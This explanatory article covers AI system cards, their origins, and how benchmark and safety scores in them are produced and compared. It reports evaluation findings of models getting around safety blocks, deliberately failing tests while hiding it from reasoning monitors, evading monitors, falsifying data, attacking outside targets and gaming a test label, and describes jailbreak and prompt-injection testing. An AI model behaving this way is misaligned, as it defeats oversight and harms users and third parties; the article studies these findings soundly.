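# AI system cards and the benchmark scores in them, from preview to general release

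## What a system card is

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its models, usually on the day the model comes out. It describes how the developer tested the model, what it found, and what safeguards it put in place before letting people use it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish system cards for their leading models. Many cards also include the model's benchmark scores, which are its results on fixed sets of test tasks. Readers use these scores to compare models.

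Not every developer uses the term "system card". Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, which *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts as system cards despite their name. Anthropic's own usage is inconsistent. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an entry of February 6 records a change from "model card" to "system card" on one page. An entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card", although the title page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reads "System Card". Scope is therefore a better way than title to tell the two kinds of document apart. A model card, in the original sense, documents a single trained model, while a system card also covers what surrounds the model in use, such as filters, usage rules and monitoring.

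### From model cards to system cards

Model cards came before system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed them and was presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Makers of electronic components ship datasheets that give each part's performance under different conditions, but machine learning had no equivalent, and users discovered faults only after a model was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

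As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a "short (one to two page)" record with nine headings, running from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. The main part was a table of results broken down by group, because a good average can hide a bad result for some of the people affected. Developers were also prompted to state which version of the model the card described and how it differed from earlier versions. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

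The format spread widely, largely because Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, adopted it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers some 32,000 model cards and includes an experiment in which the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that over half of Hugging Face repositories have incomplete documentation. The format was invented to address fairness between groups, but *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), which compared ethics guidelines with a sample of ten real cards, found that developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability and tended to leave out fairness.

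Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argued for documenting whole systems. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, February 2022) proposed "System Cards" that would show a system's components and how they interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains the argument with an example. An image-recognition model can be part of a system that removes harmful posts, or of one that recommends posts a user may like. Its model card would be the same in both cases, but the consequences of an error would be quite different.

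Meta's first card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed, and Meta later published 22 cards on ranking and recommendation in Facebook and Instagram. The cards were meant for ordinary users who wondered why they were seeing a particular post. Meta also foresaw that a card would go out of date as the system changed and that too much detail could help an attacker, and both problems still apply.

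OpenAI adopted the name but changed its meaning. Its card for DALL·E 2, an image generator, is in an online repository named after the model's preview, which OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) dates to April 2022. OpenAI's better-known *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) is 60 pages long. In a footnote, OpenAI credits model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that "system" here includes usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. But the card is about the dangers of one new model and the work done to reduce them before launch. More than 50 outside experts probed GPT-4 for weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Unlike Meta's cards, cards of this kind are safety reports on a release, which is what people in the field now usually mean by "system card".

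The cards have also grown longer. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) puts the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published on April 7, 2026, at 244 pages, more than a hundred times the length Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, is 232 pages long, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

OpenAI now publishes its system cards as web pages, which it keeps editing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and by September 29 its change log had six entries. One corrects results on a set of health tests, and two others add appendices on further models and a new product. Anthropic publishes PDFs but revises them too. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an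 older one. Anyone citing a card should therefore note the version date as well as the title.

### Documents that resemble it

A system card usually comes out with a launch post, an announcement on the developer's own site that presents the product. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* opens with claims of leadership in several fields and near-perfect scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. The system card for the same model opens with seven points about safety, one of which is bad news. Developers put the scores in different places. OpenAI put Astra's headline figures in the launch post, whereas Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has a full table comparing the model with its rivals. A reader looking for a particular number may need both documents, and should note which one it came from.

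A technical report is closer to a research paper and describes the model and its performance for other specialists. System cards and technical reports were not clearly separated at first. OpenAI (2023) attached the GPT-4 system card to the technical report, after the appendix, so the card's page numbers begin at 41.

Risk reports are newer than system cards, and they argue for a conclusion. On the same day as the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on the danger that the model might act against its developer's intentions. It begins with a threat model, an account of the specific ways harm could come about. It then explains the method of assessment and works through the evidence, including how well the model can keep a secret. A risk report weighs test results like those in a system card to judge how likely a catastrophe is. The two can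 refer to each other. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and referred to its August risk report for the reasons.

### The basic terms in one example

A company training a model to write software might test it on 200 programming problems, with a fixed rule for what counts as solved. The problems and the rule together make a benchmark.

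During training, the company regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each saved state is called a checkpoint. In March, the company lets thirty business customers try one checkpoint in a preview. It then trains the model further, and in May it offers a later checkpoint to anyone who pays, in what is called the general release.

Running a model on a benchmark requires software called a harness, which gives the model each problem, lets it run code and keeps track of what it has done so far. The company also sets the reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model may use before it answers. A grader then decides whether each answer is right. Here the grader is a program that runs the submitted code against hidden checks, but on other benchmarks it may be a person or another AI model.

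In March, the preview solves 160 of the 200 problems (80%) at the highest effort. In May, the company tests the released model at medium effort in a new harness, and it solves 150 (75%). The two percentages alone don't show whether the model became worse, or improved but lost points because of the lower effort or the new harness.

The released product also has safeguards, which are protections outside the weights. One is a classifier, a smaller program that looks for requests to write malicious code and blocks them. Suppose the company repeats the May test with the classifier on, and the classifier wrongly blocks six problems that the model would have solved. The score falls to 144 out of 200, or 72%, though the weights have not changed.

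Real cards contain all of these things, though often less neatly organised. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4: "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safety measures, and "GPT-4-launch", the version it released. To measure how often GPT-4's summaries included invented facts that were not in the source text, OpenAI had both human reviewers and GPT-4 itself grade them.

A harness can itself be a product. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated Codex, the harness in which the model operates a computer, to make that work faster. The launch post reports time alongside scores. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Limits on computation also matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a correction that replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited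 token budget". A token is a short piece of text, and a token budget caps how many the model may use. The correction changes no score, but a score achieved without a cap means something different from one achieved under a cap.

A system card can report some results with safeguards on and others with them off. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests of harmful requests without the system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves, but ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for minors in place.

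"Preview" is the least precise of these terms. For DALL·E 2, it meant an early stage of release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* reports that a small group of trusted users had access in April 2022 and that a public beta followed in July. When the card for Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic had no general release planned because it judged the model too good at finding security flaws in software. Two months later, the company released a newer model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes these as two configurations of the same model, with Fable 5 as the one for general use.

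### A report by the party under test

A system card gives outsiders information that they could not otherwise get. Only OpenAI and its invited testers could use GPT-4-early, but the card includes its answers to dangerous questions next to the launch version's refusals. Developers also disclose some things that are plainly against their commercial interest. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

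Still, the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the report. In 2023, OpenAI called the GPT-4 card "not comprehensive" and its printed examples "cherry picked", and conceded that its red teamers came mostly from English-speaking, Western countries. A developer can have good reasons for its choice of tests and still produce results that are hard for outsiders to interpret. For Astra, OpenAI built a set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, so that there would be room to measure progress. OpenAI warns that the error rates on that set don't represent ordinary use. It also warns that readers should not generally compare scores in older cards with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

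Capability scores have the same weakness. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) shows Mythos Preview ahead of the best publicly reported competitor in 17 of 18 comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points in those 17. Anthropic supplied all of these figures, without independent verification.

Outside groups also test the models. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But readers of a card usually get these findings through the developer's summary, which can be wrong. In its next-day corrections to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. When an outside tester has published its findings separately, the original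 is worth reading.

Much then depends on the developer's reputation. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, took Anthropic's word on the model's hacking ability because large technology and security firms were already working with the model and a false claim would quickly backfire. He was much less sure about the model's good behaviour, since a capable enough model would look well behaved in tests whether or not it was. This distinction seems right, because other companies can soon check claims about software flaws, which gives a developer reason to be careful. No such check exists yet for claims about what a model would do outside the tests, and the developer may not know either.

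## What system cards contain

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers most of what a current system card can contain, from training data to tests by outside groups. It includes results with safeguards on and with them off, as well as results for a checkpoint that preceded the release and for a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Anyone quoting a number from the card has to find out which of these setups produced it.

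### The GPT-6 Astra card, part by part

The part on training data takes up a few paragraphs. OpenAI describes the data as "diverse datasets", which it filtered in part to reduce personal information. It says the model learned to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It names no sources and gives no quantities, which is normal for the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists training data and training compute (the processing power used to train a model) among the subjects companies are most opaque about.

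The refusal tests mix requests that the model should decline with harmless ones that it should answer, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first kind. In biology, Astra scored 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless requests it scored 0.978, slightly below Sol's 0.989. These scores cover the model's own responses, without the monitoring software that is normally used with it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, used its own questions to test a version with safeguards and found a similar trade-off. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse (Sol refused 66.2%) and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones (Sol allowed 99%).

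A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's training to refuse. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks and against attackers that adapt over several turns, again without the production safeguards. In the adaptive test, Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI generated the fixed prompts using attacker models instructed to defeat GPT models, which partly explains the low scores of earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes them a fairer check. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra together with its safeguards, and could see which layer had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

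Prompt injection is an attack through material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page with hidden instructions. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that develops such attacks, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds at 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI's figure is an average over individual queries, so the two results for Astra are not directly comparable. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.03). Gray Swan also used its own collection of 1,810 attacks, which may be harder, and tested a checkpoint with safeguards on.

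For health, OpenAI uses HealthBench, a public benchmark that scores answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Sol's adjusted score was 60.5. These are the corrected scores, and OpenAI doesn't specify in this part whether safeguards were on.

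To measure hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error and counted how often each model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI shows the results in a chart and says in the text that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than Sol. The users had flagged mistakes by earlier models, so the choice of conversations may favour any new model. The alignment section gives a number for a related result. When a task needed web search and the search tool was missing, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra at maximum reasoning effort.

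Alignment here means whether the model does what its users and developer intend. In one test, after a reviewing model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, where the obstacle was an ordinary warning such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended and ran them without system-level safeguards.

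Results in OpenAI's tests of office work depend a good deal on the instructions the model is given. The tests put the model in realistic email, sales and project software and count unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments. Without extra instructions, Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user before acting, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's advantage is larger in the first pair of numbers, but users get the confirmation policy by default, so the second pair is closer to what they would see.

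OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave once the company's own staff were using it. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn, and used a monitoring model to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. Another AI model simulated the software tools. A judge that saw the real and simulated versions side by side mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it was guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's in 2.8%. Because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, OpenAI repeated the comparison without the cases in which either model voiced suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

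A separate part deals with monitorability, which is how easily an observer can detect misbehaviour. Much of it concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When testers told the models to follow a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. The higher rate is worse, because a model that can control its reasoning could use it to mislead. OpenAI also told both models to fail a test of dangerous knowledge on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The test gives no evidence that Astra would do this without being told to, but low scores on danger tests are less reassuring when a model can hide that it is failing on purpose.

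Those danger tests take up the longest part of the card. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Interpreting these tests requires some care about how OpenAI counts refusals and which version it uses.

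One biology test has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 38 of them (63.33%) correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%. Many of the remaining responses were refusals. When OpenAI counts those as correct, on the assumption that the model might have known the answer, the score rises to 90% and Astra passes the baseline. OpenAI treats the higher score as a cautious upper limit. On a set of virology questions from SecureBio, the same adjustment raises the score from 55.78% to 63.11%. SecureBio excluded refused questions and reported 57.8% for a pre-release checkpoint on its virology test. All three virology scores are far above the expert threshold of 31%, so Astra passes regardless of how refusals are treated.

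For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also reports scores from helpful-only models. In one test, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals, and OpenAI compares its predictions with unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45, both well below the 0.75 threshold. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary. In self-improvement, Astra solved 78.05% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which is still below the threshold for High.

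The part on safeguards describes the software and rules around the model. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model reviews them and can block the answer. Vetted security researchers can apply for a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that require a working demonstration of a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warns that its monitor for misaligned behaviour can miss things, and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

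### How developers' documents differ

The many benchmarks in Astra's card cover safety, health and dangerous abilities, while the scores for general ability are in the launch post. The card also includes questions from GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two well-known tests of academic knowledge, but OpenAI uses them to test whether Astra can control its written reasoning.

Anthropic puts general capability results in the card itself. The abstract for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists a detailed assessment of capabilities first, followed by safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty and alignment. The result for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines images and text, is in section 2.19.2, according to the card's changelog. By June the order had changed. The executive summary for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic published in May, begins with tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's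 Preparedness Framework. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has the BenchCAD benchmark in section 8.15.4.

Anthropic has a practical reason to keep capability scores in the card, since some of its safety conclusions depend on them. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. Readers can't judge the claim about capability without seeing how the two models compare on general tasks. Anthropic's September card covers two configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so a score from it needs a note of which one the test used.

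OpenAI's system cards can look thin beside Anthropic's 200-page ones. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI does not publish "giant doorstops" like Anthropic's, and called the GPT-5.5 card stingy by comparison. That complaint would be harder to make about the Astra card, which has more than 50 figures and over 20 tables.

Companies emphasize different things in their system cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models of late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 document had detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability as well as safety. Meta's Llama 4 document covered the environmental footprint, fine-tuning and quantization, which shrinks a model to run on cheaper hardware. Meta lets people download and run Llama 4 themselves, and they need this information. xAI's Grok 4.1 document concentrated on refusals, resistance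 to attack and dual-use risk, which comes from knowledge that could serve both good and harmful ends. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety tests, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card had the most detailed account of the system, including studies of the model's internal workings and welfare.

These differences make models harder to compare. To compare Astra with a Claude model on general ability, a reader has to take Astra's scores from the launch post and Claude's from the system card. Anthropic describes its test conditions next to the score. The Opus 4.8 card, for example, gives the token budget in the numbered section on the relevant test. OpenAI's notes on safeguards and versions apply to the tests in Astra's card, but readers can't assume that they also apply to the scores in the launch post. Corrections to the card also don't automatically reach the launch post.

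Readers can also wrongly conclude that a developer has not disclosed something when the information is in another document. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured this error in *ES-Trace* for 26 models that write code. They scored disclosure on 20 ethical topics, such as licensing, energy use and workers' pay, on a scale up to 5. The average was 1.77 when they read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' references to technical papers and other documents. The wider search also changed the apparent trend. Among the large changes between releases, the cards alone showed 14 declines in disclosure and 7 improvements, whereas the full set of documents showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. Xu and colleagues studied ethical sourcing, not benchmark scores, but anyone who looks for Astra's mathematics results only in its system card could make the same mistake. They also found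 that following references has its own risk, because a reference can lead to a document about a different version of the model.

### Public, private and outside results

The results in a card come from three kinds of source, and a reader can check different things about each.

Public benchmarks are the easiest to examine, because outsiders can usually see the tasks and the scoring rule, and sometimes a table of other models' results. But developers may change how a benchmark is scored. OpenAI did this with SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in the engines that run code on web pages. OpenAI decided that the benchmark's public grader was not accurate enough and added an AI agent to audit each solution. This may well be an improvement, and OpenAI has asked the benchmark's maintainers to adopt it. Until they do, Astra's score isn't directly comparable with one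 from the original grader.

Public tasks can also leak into training data. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore made a private version with flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than Sol. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions.

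A reader who doubts a score on a public benchmark could, in principle, rerun the benchmark to check it. Ordinary customers mostly cannot do this for the cyber benchmarks, because the released model's safeguards block the work the tests require. Health and general knowledge benchmarks are easier to rerun.

Private internal tests avoid most of the leakage, but readers must trust the questions and the grading. One of OpenAI's new tests, Sandbox Bench, has 22 hacking challenges, of which Astra solved 10 and Sol one. OpenAI withholds the names of the affected software because nearly all of the flaws were previously unknown and the software's makers need time to fix them. That is a good reason, but without the names readers can check little beyond the arithmetic and whether OpenAI states the version and the number of attempts.

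Faults in a private test also tend to be found only if the developer looks for them. OpenAI had a biology test in which the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide how many of the five were correct. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim checkpoints had inferred the number from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". OpenAI disclosed this and retired the test. An outsider could not have noticed the fault from the scores alone.

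The outside evaluations reported in system cards vary a lot in who did the testing, on which version of the model, for how long and with what access. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and Astra often voiced a suspicion that it was being tested.

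Outside results are most useful where they disagree with the developer's. OpenAI planted an insecure service next to some extremely hard hacking tasks, to see whether a model would cheat by attacking it. Sol did so in 55.4% of cases at maximum effort and Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that the test covers little beyond two planted services. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar test, a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra acted this way because it realised that the targets were fake. Even so, OpenAI's result alone would make Astra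 seem safer than the evidence supports.

Test results also conflict on hacking ability, and this conflict matters more because Astra's Critical rating depends on it. To meet the threshold for that rating, a model must be able to attack well-protected real systems on its own. In OpenAI's trials, Astra broke into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. It first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

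The test conditions may account for the difference. In its own trials, OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning effort and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular's environments had no public internet access. Either way, the evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems comes from OpenAI's private trials, and OpenAI withholds the product names. This finding goes against the company's commercial interest, so it is easier to believe than a private finding that the model is safe.

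### Measuring how much developers disclose

The AI Transparency Atlas is one of two research projects that have tried to measure documentation across the industry. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 model cards from Hugging Face, sorted the content into 11 categories and marked each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the technical categories of architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65%, and bias and uses to avoid each appeared in about 60%, though the entries on safety and bias were often superficial. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

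In a caption, Mamirov and colleagues claim that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%", but their text supports this only for interpretability. There is a gap between technical and safety documentation, but it is smaller than the caption implies, and much of it comes from cards that mention a subject but contain little detail on it. Most of these cards come from outside the handful of companies that publish long system cards, so the percentages are a poor guide to a document like Astra's.

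The cards also lack standard section names. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. They propose that developers report 20 to 30 core fields for every important model in a format that software can read, including the model's main benchmarks under their exact names.

A second exercise used an automated system to score 50 models. The system searched the web for public documents on each topic, and three language models then voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or missing. The run cost less than $3. Safety evaluation and critical risks together make up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, and most providers fell below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, where they missed 148 of a possible 200 points. They also lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations and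 116 of 200 on child safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores companies instead of individual documents. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself and what happens after release. For the December 2025 edition, the latest that could be found, Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and scored 13. Most of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices, and the team gathered public information on six, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

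The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and raised the standard for several others. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria but still presents the fall as a decline. Some of the fall does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The averages don't show how much of the 18-point drop comes from such cases and how much from the stricter criteria.

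Wan and colleagues found that companies commonly disclose evaluation results for both capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to reproduce them. Only some companies let third parties test a model before release. Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, as well as some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were its reward scheme for people who report faults and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

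xAI is near the top of the Atlas and joint last in the Index. The two projects ask different questions. Nearly half of the Atlas score depends on whether public documents discuss safety tests and severe risks, which were the main subjects of xAI's document for Grok 4.1. The Index has 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs alone, and some require specifics such as the five largest sources for each type of training data. A company can therefore write at length about refusals and jailbreaks, do well in the Atlas, and still disclose very little about how it built the model.

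## Why developers publish benchmark results

Developers that disclose little about how they built a model still publish pages of test results for it. Some of these results help them decide which safeguards the model needs, and others help them sell it. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish summaries of certain safety tests, although a typical card contains much more than the law requires.

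### Scores and safety thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised stronger safeguards for models that pass certain levels of dangerous ability, so both have to estimate that ability before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows how scores lead to a decision. The card covers two models that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August, an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It rates a model Critical if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all of the engineering without human help.

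Testing either ability directly would mean trying to make a weapon. OpenAI instead tests skills that it thinks an attacker would struggle to acquire, and gives each test an "indicative threshold", the score it treats as a sign that the model has reached the level.

| Test | Level | Task | Threshold | Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 350 questions on laboratory problems | 31% | Above |
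| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 44.14% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Above, counting refusals as correct |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Above |
| Protein binding | Critical | Find the one protein in five that binds to a target | 30% | Below |
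| DNA design | Critical | Design DNA that binds to given proteins better than a free tool's designs do | 90% of comparisons won | Below |
| AAV capsid packaging | Critical | Predict how well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | Not run |

Sol exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for High but on neither of the two that OpenAI ran for Critical, so OpenAI rated it High. Luna also exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for High.

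Most of the thresholds for High come from measurements of people. OpenAI gave ProtocolQA to 19 scientists with PhDs and TroubleshootingBench to 12, and used the 80th percentile score. For the virology questions, it used SecureBio's results from 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The thresholds for protein binding and DNA design are less firm because they rest on a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists. On the protein test, picking a candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, which is ten percentage points below the threshold. The finding that Sol is below Critical therefore depends on where OpenAI set its thresholds as well as on the model's scores.

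The protein test also appears to be the one OpenAI later retired because of the revealing label. If the label had any effect, it would have raised Sol's score, so it doesn't weaken the finding that Sol fell short.

OpenAI skipped the third Critical test because it decides the rating by majority, and two results below the threshold had already determined the outcome. The July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on that test, against a threshold of 0.600. Without a new result, readers can't tell whether the August version had moved closer to the threshold.

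Developers can also use general ability scores in place of a test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI didn't run its self-improvement tests on the August models, on the grounds that Sol performed much like the July version in "several intelligence evaluations". Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test in that area. These inferences are only as reliable as the comparison between the two models, so even someone interested only in safety has a reason to care how a developer produces its ordinary benchmark scores.

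Anthropic, like OpenAI, distinguishes known weapons from new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a summary by hugobowne, describes the lower level, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model with the same protections.

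In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not reached the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A year earlier, uncertainty had led to the opposite result, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help those safeguards are meant for. Anthropic made the two decisions under different versions of its policy, but they show that a score near the threshold does not determine the outcome by itself.

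Scores also carry less weight at Anthropic than they used to. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, which summarises part of the Mythos Preview card, the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, so those tests could no longer show that a danger was absent. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out how much the CB-2 decision now depends on evaluations that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knows of dates from the Opus 4.8 card in May. Trials with human participants can be more realistic, but outsiders can hardly repeat them.

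The definition of the threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to mean helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but as ConductAtlas describes it, the new wording looks harder to meet, since helping a team is easier than replacing world-leading specialists. Anyone comparing CB-2 decisions for two models should check that both used the same definition.

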